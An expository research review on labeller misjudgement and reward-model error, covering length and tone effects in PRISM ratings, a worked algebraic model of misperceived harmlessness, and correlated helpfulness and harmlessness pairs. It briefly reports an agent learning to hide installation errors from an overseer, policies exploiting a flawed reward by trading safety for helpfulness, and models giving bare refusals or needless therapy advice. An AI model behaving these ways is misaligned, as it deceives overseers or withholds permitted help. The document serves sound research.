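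These results are from 2023, and newer models have replaced all five. People may still read responses the same way even if error rates have changed, and the 2025 experiment found a similar effect of tone. If the remaining errors are harder to find, labellers will have even more reason to rely on cues.

### Length and other visible features

The hidden instructions in Hosking and colleagues' experiment produced larger differences in tone than most labellers see. Chen and colleagues instead studied ordinary conversations from PRISM, a public dataset. Crowdworkers in 35 countries chatted with models about their values, a controversial topic or anything they liked. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the crowdworker rated every answer from 1 to 100.

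Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote each one and its position on the screen. The table shows how the rating changed with each feature when the others stayed the same. One standard deviation is roughly a typical difference between answers to the same message.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating per standard deviation |
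|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off ending, invented dialogue or heavy repetition) | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases, such as advice to consult a professional | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers, such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length was the measured feature most strongly associated with ratings, though a typical participant's ratings within one conversation spanned 52 points. All the measured features, the model's identity and the position on the screen together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

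The result for length does not show that people mistook long answers for good ones, because many participants may simply have wanted more detail. Half the answers had 57 words or fewer, and a length limit cut off about 13% mid-sentence. The association was stronger for longer messages and controversial topics. It fell to 1.84 points later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, so the larger figure may partly reflect other differences between the models' answers.

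A better test of inference is whether length was associated with ratings of another attribute. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening answer on seven attributes, including whether it was "factual and informative". They tended to rate it as more factual and informative when it was longer relative to the other answers. The association was 0.09 standard deviations per standard deviation of the difference in length, or 0.16 when Chen and colleagues used the answer's own length. Both figures are small, but no other feature they measured was more closely associated with this rating. The density of numbers and names, their rough measure of factual content, was almost unrelated to it.

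Whether this is an error depends on how accurate the long answers were, and nobody independently checked the facts in the PRISM answers. In a separate study, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that longer responses have lower factual precision, meaning that a smaller share of their claims are correct. They conclude that this happens mainly because models gradually run out of reliable knowledge. A long answer can still contain more correct facts in total. Since the PRISM question asked about informativeness and factuality together, participants could have been right that a long answer was more informative but wrong that it was more factual.

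Length can also affect whether people notice an error. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people answered questions after seeing an AI system's answer, which was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, their estimated chance of still answering correctly was 25% if the AI answer was short, 54% if it was medium and 31% if it was long. When it was right, their chance was between 71% and 81%. Greater trust in longer text would not explain why short wrong answers misled people the most.

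In PRISM, people rated answers with more lists and headings than the alternatives as slightly more helpful and creative, and answers with more refusal language as slightly less so. These associations may reflect accurate judgements, since lists can make an answer easier to use and refusals can make it useless. Researchers would have to compare ratings of the same content with and without lists to find out whether people took the formatting itself as a sign of helpfulness.

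### What people say they want

Before the conversations, PRISM participants rated how important various attributes were to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether people gave higher ratings to answers that were strong on the attributes they considered most important. The result depended on how the researchers measured the attributes.

The first measures were simple counts of text features, such as cautionary phrases for safety, or numbers and capitalised words for factuality. When someone ranked an attribute one standard deviation higher among their own priorities, the reward they gave to its text measure rose by 0.08 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. People could still have been right about their own values, because someone who cares about safety may not want more warnings, and a sentence full of dates can be false.

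Chen and colleagues then looked at how other participants had rated each model on the same attribute. For example, people who cared about creativity might favour answers from models that others found creative. The average on this measure was 0.93 points, compared with 0.42 for a combination of text features weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions. So stated priorities matched the attributes people perceived in the models better than they matched the text features.

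Ratings of perceived attributes may themselves contain a halo effect. Averaged over participants, the models' scores on different attributes correlated at 0.92, so a model rated highly on one attribute tended to be rated highly on all of them. As with Thorndike's officers, the correlation alone does not prove a halo effect. A general impression also could not explain the whole result, because people evidently distinguished between the attributes to some extent. When Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the models' scores on a different attribute, the average figure fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they used the right attribute but removed the quality that all the attributes shared, it was still 0.29. They added this comparison after writing their analysis plan and treat it as exploratory.

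Participants' written feedback was more informative about how length affected their ratings than their priorities were. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for longer or shorter answers in this feedback. They found requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter answers from 7%. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. The estimated relationship implies that someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would give length less than half the usual weight. The pattern also held when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations, so people were not just justifying a rating they had already given.

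The rules missed about four in five requests, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples, and roughly a quarter of the messages they flagged were false alarms. Knowing about the requests also hardly helped to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A basic statistical model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of the pairs correctly, and adding the requests improved this by 0.13 percentage points. Asking people directly about length therefore helps those collecting labels to understand what the labels reward, but not to predict an individual choice.

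The same data were too sparse to profile individual labellers reliably. Labellers seemed to differ in how much they rewarded length, but the median labeller had only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets were almost unrelated. A developer would need many more ratings from each person to identify labellers who rely heavily on length.

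Participants also rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice of an answer. These influence ratings closely followed how strong they thought the answer was on that attribute, and were only weakly related to measured features such as length. The link was fairly specific to each attribute. For example, an answer's creativity rating was much more strongly related to the reported influence of creativity than to that of other attributes. This is evidence against a single impression determining everything participants reported. But participants gave both sets of ratings together, after the conversation and in similar words, so they may have made the two consistent afterwards.

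People can also accept a choice they never made. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants compared unfamiliar texts, and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their recorded preferences. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. When labellers explain why they preferred a response, they may therefore partly be giving reasons for whichever response the screen shows as their choice. A developer can learn more about the influence of length by comparing ratings of longer and shorter responses than by asking labellers for their reasons.

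### Beliefs about helpfulness and harmlessness

No published experiment appears to have asked labellers how strongly they think helpfulness and harmlessness go together in AI responses. Hosking and colleagues intended to cover harm, but dropped the category from their second experiment after crowdworkers marked fewer than 1% of responses in the first as harmful. Their prompts requested summaries and product descriptions, which left little opportunity for harmful responses.

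PRISM includes ratings of perceived safety only for the answers that participants chose. These averaged 85 out of 100, which left little room for differences. Coherence was the feature most closely associated with perceived safety, at about 0.04, while cautionary phrases had no detectable association. This is what we would expect if people took well-finished writing as a sign of safety, but the association is tiny, and answers with invented dialogue may have contained more objectionable material. The near-zero effect of cautionary phrases on ratings also doesn't mean that people didn't value harmlessness, since a harmless recipe needs no warning and dangerous instructions can include several.

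In the closest experiments, people judged AI systems from descriptions. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with almost 4,000 participants. In one, people read that experts had found either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI to be very high or very low in intelligence, or in morality. They expected Tom or OmegaAI to be more moral when described as high in intelligence, and more intelligent when described as high in morality. In another study, people rated the morality of Tom or the AI before and after reading about a breakthrough that greatly increased his or its intelligence. The ratings rose by 0.89 points more for the AI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

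Those results could reflect a general good impression rather than a belief about how the two qualities are related. In the last study, however, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how much they would expect morality to change if intelligence increased. People still expected morality to rise. Researchers could similarly ask labellers how much safer or more harmful they would expect a reply to be if it became more helpful.

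Labellers' answers are hard to predict. In two of Myers and Everett's pilot studies, people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral and also more dangerous. "Harmless" resembles both "moral" and "not dangerous", so the first result suggests that labellers would expect a more intelligent AI to be more harmless, and the second suggests that they would expect it to be less so. Participants also judged a whole system rather than a particular reply, as in the studies of risk and benefit. A labeller might expect a capable AI system to behave well and still think that a detailed answer to a question about explosives is more harmful than a less detailed one.

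The experiment would also have to allow for inconsistent judgements of harm. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how people rated pairs of prompts that should have received equivalent ratings of harm. They classed the difference between a person's two ratings as excessive in 16.7% of cases. For one pair about a nuclear reactor, the average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. When judgements are this inconsistent, one rating of helpfulness and one of harmlessness from each labeller would give a poor estimate of how closely that labeller connects the two. Asking labellers directly about the connection may not be enough either, since Well and colleagues' students could use a relationship better than they could describe it. Researchers could also ask labellers to guess how harmful a reply is from a description of how helpful it is, and compare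 those guesses with their answers to the direct question.

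## How a misjudged attribute changes the learned weights

Simple algebra shows how labellers' beliefs about helpfulness and harmlessness would change a reward model, even without measurements of those beliefs. The model and numbers below are invented for illustration.

### From a misjudgement to a weight

Suppose that a labeller's true reward for a response, meaning the value they would give it if they knew everything relevant, is the weighted sum from before:

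r = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂

Here z₁ is helpfulness and z₂ is harmlessness, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The labeller sees helpfulness correctly but sees harmlessness only in part, and fills in the rest from helpfulness:

perceived z₂ = k × z₂ + (1 − k) × b × z₁

The number k measures how accurately the labeller sees harmlessness, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and b is the correlation they perceive between helpfulness and harmlessness. If both are 0.5, a reply of average harmlessness that is two standard deviations more helpful than average will seem half a standard deviation more harmless than it is.

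A statistician with an imprecise measure of harmlessness would make the same kind of guess, setting b to the real correlation and choosing a higher k when the measure was more precise. The imprecision would also add random error to the choices, but this wouldn't change the ratio of the weights much.

The labeller chooses according to perceived harmlessness. Putting it into the reward in place of the real value gives

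perceived reward = (w₁ + (1 − k) × b × w₂) × z₁ + k × w₂ × z₂

A reward model fitted to these choices will learn the two weights in this formula if it can detect both attributes in the text and has plenty of varied data. The weight on harmlessness shrinks from w₂ to k × w₂, because the labeller reacts only to the part of it they see. The weight on helpfulness goes up if b is positive and down if b is negative, because the labeller treats helpfulness as evidence about harmlessness.

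The table uses true weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, with k at 0.5. The last column shows how the reward changes for a response that gains one unit of helpfulness and loses two of harmlessness.

| What the labeller believes | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Harmlessness given up for one unit of helpfulness | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees harmlessness perfectly (true reward) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
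| Helpful replies are safer (b = 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | +0.3 |
| No connection (b = 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| Helpful replies are more dangerous (b = −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | +0.1 |

The last column could describe the neat kettle reply with the bleach, compared with a vaguer, safe reply. Labellers should reject the bleach reply, but all three mistaken labellers lean towards it. The one who expects helpful replies to be safer perceives a loss of 0.75 units of harmlessness instead of 2. The suspicious one perceives a loss of 1.25, which is still too small to outweigh the extra help. Even a b of −1 would only produce a tie, so no belief about the correlation can make up for missing half of the harm in this example.

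The error can also make the reward model undervalue helpfulness. Suppose a labeller's true weights are 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, again with k = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The learned weights are then 0 and 0.4. If a bare refusal and a "hostage negotiator" reply are equally safe, the reward model will score them equally, although this labeller prefers the more useful one. In general, the learned trade-off rate favours helpfulness too much when b is above −w₁/w₂ and too little when b is below it. The error therefore reverses only if a labeller cares more about harmlessness than helpfulness and strongly distrusts helpful replies.

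### Why the error appears late

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness really do correlate at 0.5 in the responses, so the labeller with a b of 0.5 is right about the relationship. Responses one standard deviation more helpful than average are then half a standard deviation more harmless on average, and the labeller's average judgement of them matches this. The same holds at every level of helpfulness, so an auditor who compared the labeller's average harmlessness ratings with an expert's would find no bias.

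If differences between responses are normally distributed, the learned reward and the true reward rank the two responses the same way in about 94% of pairs. The rankings differ only on conflict pairs where each extra unit of helpfulness comes with a loss of 1.5 to 3.5 units of harmlessness, and such pairs are rare when the attributes are positively correlated. Testing the reward model on new choices by the same labeller would not reveal these errors, because the test labels would contain the same mistake.

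The learned weights are 0.7 and 0.2, while the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A correct belief about the correlation makes the labeller's guesses right on average for these responses, but the learned weights are still wrong.

The difference matters once developers train an AI system to raise the learned reward. A unit of helpfulness now adds 0.7 to that reward and a unit of harmlessness only 0.2, so the system can raise it by trading harmlessness for helpfulness. If its responses gain five units of helpfulness and lose ten units of harmlessness, the learned reward rises by 1.5 while the true reward falls by 1. The new responses no longer follow the pattern that made the labeller's guesses reasonable. If the correlation fell to −0.5, agreement between the two rewards would drop to about 86% of pairs. That figure understates the problem, because training favours the responses that score highest,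 including those the reward model overrates.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a related danger. Learned rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it, and in a simple constructed example, even a slight mixture led to severe misalignment. In the kettle case, the reward model rewards helpfulness partly because the labeller took it as a sign of safety.

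Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied the general case of a person who sees only part of what an AI system does. They assume the person forms a belief about the rest and compares behaviours by the reward expected under that belief. A standard reward model then learns how good the behaviour looks to that person. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the person sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so a clean log may come from a failed installation. If the person isn't suspicious enough of clean logs, training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

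Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal person who knows exactly how the system tends to behave and reasons perfectly about what they cannot see. For that person, the average perceived reward equals the average true reward. They call this case unrealistic, and labels collected before training could not meet its conditions anyway, because training changes how the system behaves. Updating labellers' beliefs about the correlation would not be enough either. In the example above, a labeller who learned that the correlation had fallen to −0.5 would still lean towards the reply with the bleach.

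### The same choices from different values

The mistaken labeller in the example chooses as if their weights were 0.7 and 0.2. A labeller who sees harmlessness perfectly and really has those weights would choose with the same probabilities on every pair. When one response is one unit more helpful and two units less harmless than the other, both labellers pick it 57% of the time. The mistaken labeller would pick it only 45% of the time if they could see the harm, while the other labeller already sees the harm and accepts it.

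Many other labellers would fit the same data. All four in this table produce learned weights of 0.7 and 0.2.

| True weight on helpfulness | True weight on harmlessness | Share of harmlessness seen (k) | Perceived correlation (b) | True change in reward for +1 helpfulness, −2 harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | any | +0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
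| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.2 |

The labeller in the last row cares twice as much about harmlessness as about helpfulness, while the one in the first row cares much less about harmlessness. More comparisons would make the estimated weights of 0.7 and 0.2 more precise but would not reveal which labeller made the comparisons, because the developer would still have only two estimated weights for four unknown quantities.

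Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a developer cannot settle the matter by picking the simplest explanation. They describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the same behaviour could come from a perfectly rational person who wanted exactly what they did, or from someone who wanted the opposite and failed at every step.

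Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. They argue that some absurd explanations are at least as simple as the sensible one. Their argument depends on the programming language, and they defend it only for "reasonable" languages, a term they don't define precisely. It still applies easily to labelling. Standard reward modelling in effect adopts the first account in the table, which is the simplest of the four because it needs neither k nor b. If the labeller was mistaken, this account gives the wrong values.

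Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the developer needs a normative assumption, which is a judgement about what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply it. For labelling, a natural assumption is that a choice was mistaken if the labeller would reverse it after learning the relevant facts. This works well for the bleach reply, since hardly anyone would still want it once they knew about the gas. It is harder to apply to a joke that might offend someone, because no list of facts settles how much the offence matters. Once the developer has made such an assumption, evidence from outside the original choices, such as separate labels or choices by better-informed people, can help to distinguish labellers' mistakes from their values.

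### Limited attention

In the illustration, k is the same for every pair, but in practice some harms are much easier to spot than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses what happens when attention varies in this way. It builds on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people stop gathering information when more of it would not be worth the effort.

Xing's model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in reward. Xing instead writes

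log-odds = default + attention × true difference in reward

The default covers anything that favours one response without reflecting its true reward, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. Attention is zero when the true difference has no effect on the labeller's choice. Xing derives an equation of this form from the theory for a given state of the evidence, but assumes that it can be used generally.

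In the illustration above, k and b are 0.5, so the labeller's log-odds are half the true difference in reward, plus a default of 0.4 for each extra unit of helpfulness. This is a special case of a result by Xing, who proves that the Bradley-Terry model can fit such choices exactly when attention is constant and the default is a difference between fixed scores for the two responses. The fitted reward then includes the default, and the choices contain no circular preferences or other inconsistencies from which the developer might notice the problem.

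An even split of choices can therefore mean that two responses have nearly equal value, or that one is much better in a way labellers rarely notice. Without a default, labellers choose the better response 55% of the time when the true difference is 0.2 and attention is 1, and also when the difference is 2 and attention is 0.1. The usual reward model assigns a small difference in both cases. Xing warns developers to be especially suspicious of even splits on pairs that matter for safety.

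When labellers' attention varies between pairs, the reward model can rank responses wrongly even if most labellers choose correctly on every pair. Xing gives an example with three responses, where A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. In one version, labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The difference in worth is largest between A and C, but labellers hardly notice what makes A better. The reward model ranks B first, with fitted scores of about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. B's 88% win rate over C raises its score, while A's 60% win rates hold its score down.

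The example relies on comparing each response with both of the others. Preference datasets often have only one pair per request, but a reward model generalises across requests, so similar conflicts could arise between kinds of response. It is an open question whether these conflicts are common enough to change rankings.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. Dropping ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes on 32 models. If every model had a single score, votes should show circular patterns only by chance. By Xing's measure, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was circular, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win. Uneven attention is only one possible cause, since different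 voters may want different things and a model may be better at some requests than at others.

Some mistakes produce behaviour that no reward can explain. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention whose behaviour could not be reproduced by adjusting the reward alone. A developer can infer from such a mismatch that the assumed model of the person is wrong, but not what the correct reward is. Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, any set of rewards and any levels of attention will fit the choices. Without defaults, any rewards that rank each pair as the majority did will still fit if attention can differ between pairs.

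Collecting more labels helps with noise, but many more may be needed. When attention is low, the minimum number of labels needed to find out which response is better scales with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. This assumes that labellers have no default preference. If they consistently prefer the neat reply because it looks safe, extra labels will only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

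Response times may provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when one was closer by the largest margin. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of that margin, but the time taken to make it revealed a little. But judging angles is far simpler than judging AI responses, and a labeller who confidently infers safety from neat formatting might choose quickly and still be wrong.

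### Separating goals from beliefs

People's beliefs affect the feedback they give to AI systems. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial with 211 people in a simulated navigation task, using written instructions to change what participants believed about how the environment worked. These beliefs helped to explain participants' feedback, whether they chose between two routes, corrected a route or decided when to switch the agent off. The task involved movement on a grid, so the trial provides little evidence about the size of the effect in text.

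*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how to separate goals from beliefs in a similar setting. The method learns from choices between short sequences of actions, and assumes that a person scores each sequence by adding the reward collected so far to the future reward they expect from the point where it stops. For example, a chess player may prefer sequences that capture the queen only because they expect the capture to lead to a win. The method estimates the reward and the expectation as two separate functions.

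Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot could not pass through walls, while the other believed that it could leave through one side and come back on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same goal from each. With about 15,000 comparisons, the typical error was 0.1, for rewards between 0 and 1. Learning was faster when both sequences in a comparison ended in the same place, because the expected future rewards then cancelled out.

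This success depends on several assumptions. The simulated people made their choices exactly as the method requires, apart from random noise. Their goals could be expressed as rewards for individual steps, their expectations came from one consistent picture of the future, and they saw the steps themselves correctly. The method can fail if people instead judge each step by how close it comes to the best available move and are wrong about how the environment works.

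The labeller with the kettle reply violates the most important of these assumptions, because the mistake is about the response on the screen. In the grid, expectations affect only the end of a sequence, while rewards add up along the way, so comparing sequences of different lengths and endings can separate the two effects. The labeller's mistaken belief adds (1 − k) × b × w₂ to the weight on helpfulness. Because a single reply has no such structure, we cannot distinguish this addition from a real preference for help using the choices alone.

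Lang and colleagues instead suppose that the developer already knows the person's beliefs. In the illustration, this would be enough to recover the true weights. A developer who knew that k and b were both 0.5 could divide the learned weight of 0.2 by k to get the true weight on harmlessness, 0.4. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 from 0.7 would then give the true weight on helpfulness, 0.6.

Knowing the labeller's beliefs is not always enough to recover the true weights. If the labeller cannot see harmlessness at all, k is 0 and the choices determine only the sum w₁ + b × w₂. With b at 0.5 and a learned weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the true weights could be 0.8 and 0, or 0.4 and 0.8. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when different outcomes look the same to a person, some differences in reward may not affect any choice, and no method can then recover those differences from the choices.

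The developer would also have to know k fairly accurately. Suppose k is really 0.5 but the developer thinks it is 0.7. The corrected weights are then about 0.66 and 0.29, and the reply with the bleach still gains 0.09 instead of losing 0.2. In this example, the correction gets the sign right only if the developer's estimate of k is below 0.625. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward, provided that knowing those beliefs perfectly would have identified the reward, but even a small error can matter when the two responses are close in value.

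*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how wrong the assumed model of a person can safely be when rewards are inferred from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model leads to a very large error in the reward, but the paper's example requires a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition that many natural biases seem to satisfy, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

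Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring for anyone trying to build a better model of labellers, but it depends on the assumption that a correct model would identify a unique reward. That assumption fails when the labeller cannot see harmlessness at all. They also measure the model's error by comparing how the real labeller and the modelled labeller would act given the same true reward. A developer who has only the labeller's choices doesn't know the true reward, so cannot tell how large that error is.

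## What correlated response pairs do to a reward model

A reward model can learn the wrong trade-off rate between attributes such as helpfulness and safety, even from labellers who judge every attribute correctly. Conflict pairs, in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer, give the most information about how much of one attribute a labeller would give up for the other. These pairs are rare when the more helpful response is usually also the safer one.

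### Why correlated pairs contain less information

Suppose we know how helpful and how harmless each response is, and want to estimate the two attribute weights from the labels. We can only separate the weights using the part of the difference in harmlessness that the difference in helpfulness does not predict. When the two differences have a correlation of r, that part makes up a share 1 − r² of the variation in harmlessness. The variance of each estimated weight is therefore larger than with unrelated attributes, by a factor of about

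1 / (1 − r²)

This formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and approximate for preference labels. A factor of 5 means a developer needs about five times as many labels to estimate each weight equally well.

| Correlation between the differences | Variance of each weight | Variance of the gap between the weights | Share of conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.43 | 40% |
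| 0.63 | 1.66 | 2.70 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 | 14% |

The third column matters more for trade-offs. When the attributes rise together, overestimating one weight and underestimating the other leaves most predictions unchanged. The labels therefore give quite a good estimate of the sum of the weights, but not of the gap between them. For two weights of similar size, the trade-off rate depends mainly on that gap. At a correlation of 0.9, estimating the gap takes about ten times as many labels as it would if the attributes were uncorrelated, for the same precision.

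Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive the share of conflict pairs, which is ½ − arcsin(r)/π when the differences follow a bell curve. They point out that any reward model with positive weights on both attributes ranks all the other pairs correctly, however wrong the weights are. At high correlations, the few conflict pairs tend to involve small differences, so real labellers would find them harder to judge.

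A reward model could reverse the labellers' weights, putting ¾ on truthfulness and ¼ on following instructions when the labellers put ¼ and ¾. If the attributes correlate at 0.9, the model still picks the better response in 93% of pairs. That falls to about 70% when the attributes are unrelated, and to 37% when they correlate at −0.8. If the training pairs had the 0.9 correlation, a developer who tested the model on more pairs like them would think it was nearly perfect.

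Collecting more labels reduces this imprecision, but it doesn't help if the reward model cannot detect one of the attributes. Suppose chemists label replies about descaling kettles, and a small reward model recognises neat instructions but doesn't know that bleach reacts with vinegar. Neat replies are usually safe, so the reward model gives neatness some of the credit for safety. If it can detect only helpfulness, the weight it learns is roughly

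w₁ + r × w₂

When the true weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.5, a reward model without information about harmlessness learns a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. If the correlation later falls to −0.5, the best helpfulness weight for predicting the chemists' choices is 0.4, half of what the reward model learned. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It resembles the error of a labeller who guesses harmlessness from helpfulness, but here the labellers saw the harm and only the reward model lacked that information.

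### A test with truthfulness and instruction-following

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of correlated pairs using UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model scored responses for several attributes. They used the scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, which correlate at 0.63 across the dataset. They chose the winner of each pair with a formula that weighted one score by ¼ and the other by ¾, and settled ties at random. They then selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs, in which the differences between the two scores correlated at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

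The reward models received only the text and the labels, not the scores. Each was a small network that took its input from a fixed language model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers tested them on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on a set of only conflict pairs, where the correlation was −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|
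| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed with the correlation. Accuracy on conflict pairs fell by 6.7 points between the first row and the last, almost half of the first model's advantage over guessing. The training correlation explains only part of the gap between the two test sets, because even the model trained on unrelated attributes did 4.8 points worse on conflict pairs. Those pairs are probably harder in themselves, since each response's advantage partly cancels the other's.

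Imprecise weights are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. If the reward models had received the two scores as inputs, 15,000 pairs would have been enough to estimate the weights accurately. Even with a correlation of 0.9 and ordinary labelling noise, the typical error in a weight near 0.5 would be only about 0.04. But these models had to learn to detect truthfulness and instruction-following from the text, without separate labels for each. When more truthful responses also tend to follow instructions better, a single measure of overall quality predicts the labels almost as well as two separate attributes would. That measure is much less useful when one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better.

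The size of the effect may not carry over to other reward models. Developers usually train the whole language model instead of keeping it fixed, which could make it better at telling the attributes apart. The AI model that produced the scores may also have had a halo effect, which would explain part of the correlation of 0.63. No person judged these pairs for the experiment, so the results are evidence about how reward models learn, not about how people label.

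Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem in the terms of a medical trial, with the pair of responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome. Predicting how the label would change if only truthfulness changed requires data with every combination of the attributes, including truthful responses that ignore the instructions. The estimate is poor when a combination is rare, and impossible without further assumptions when it is absent.

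### How one dataset separated helpfulness from harmlessness

The way comparisons are collected can itself remove combinations of attributes from the data. Bai and colleagues published a dataset with a helpfulness half and a harmlessness half. For the helpfulness half, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response to ordinary requests. For the harmlessness half, they red-teamed the model and picked the more harmful response, and training then treated the other response as the preferred one.

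The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, all with responses from the same early model. Later rounds used better models and added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for harmlessness. The dataset therefore contains few responses from the better models to dangerous requests.

Because crowdworkers continued each conversation from the response they picked, helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues concluded that their models had seen many examples of what not to say in response to a dangerous request, but hardly any examples of thoughtful replies. A bare refusal was easy to learn and scored well. At one stage, the models recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Training on more helpfulness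 requests partly solved this.

Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on different mixtures of the two halves, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on one half alone scored well below 50%, the result of guessing, on the other half, so it must have preferred the response that labellers had marked as worse in most of those comparisons. The researchers took this as evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are anti-correlated objectives.

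### Opposed values or opposed sampling

The same result could appear even if every labeller valued both attributes and judged them perfectly. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at −0.8 in replies to dangerous requests. A reward model trained on ordinary requests learns to choose the more helpful reply. On the dangerous requests, it will therefore choose the less harmful reply in only about 20% of pairs. The test counts the other 80% as errors, although nobody has said which reply in those pairs they would prefer overall.

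The test changed the requests and the question at the same time. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers need both judgements for the same pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had added synthetic labels to the dataset, so that every pair had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the objective matched the type of request, which it always did in the original data.

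They compared three designs, each trained on 30,000 examples and told which objective to apply:

- The base model received the objective as an extra input.
- The multi-head model built one shared description of the text, then used a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a second network that tried to guess the objective from the shared description. Training penalised descriptions that made this guess easy, to discourage the model from relying on the type of request.

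The table shows accuracy on the mismatched combinations, such as judging the helpfulness of replies to dangerous requests.

| Training examples where objective and request type matched | Base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With a perfect match in training, all three models did only slightly better than guessing on these combinations, while scoring between 64% and 68% on the familiar ones. So what they had learned about helpfulness from ordinary requests barely helped them judge helpfulness on dangerous ones. Since the objective was the same, a conflict between objectives cannot explain the failure by itself.

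The adversarial design helped only when the data included some mismatched examples. When one in ten examples was mismatched, it recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. When none were, it did slightly worse than the base model.

This experiment is more informative about sampling than about people's values, because the added labels did not come from people. All the accuracies were also low, even when the researchers assigned objectives to requests at random.

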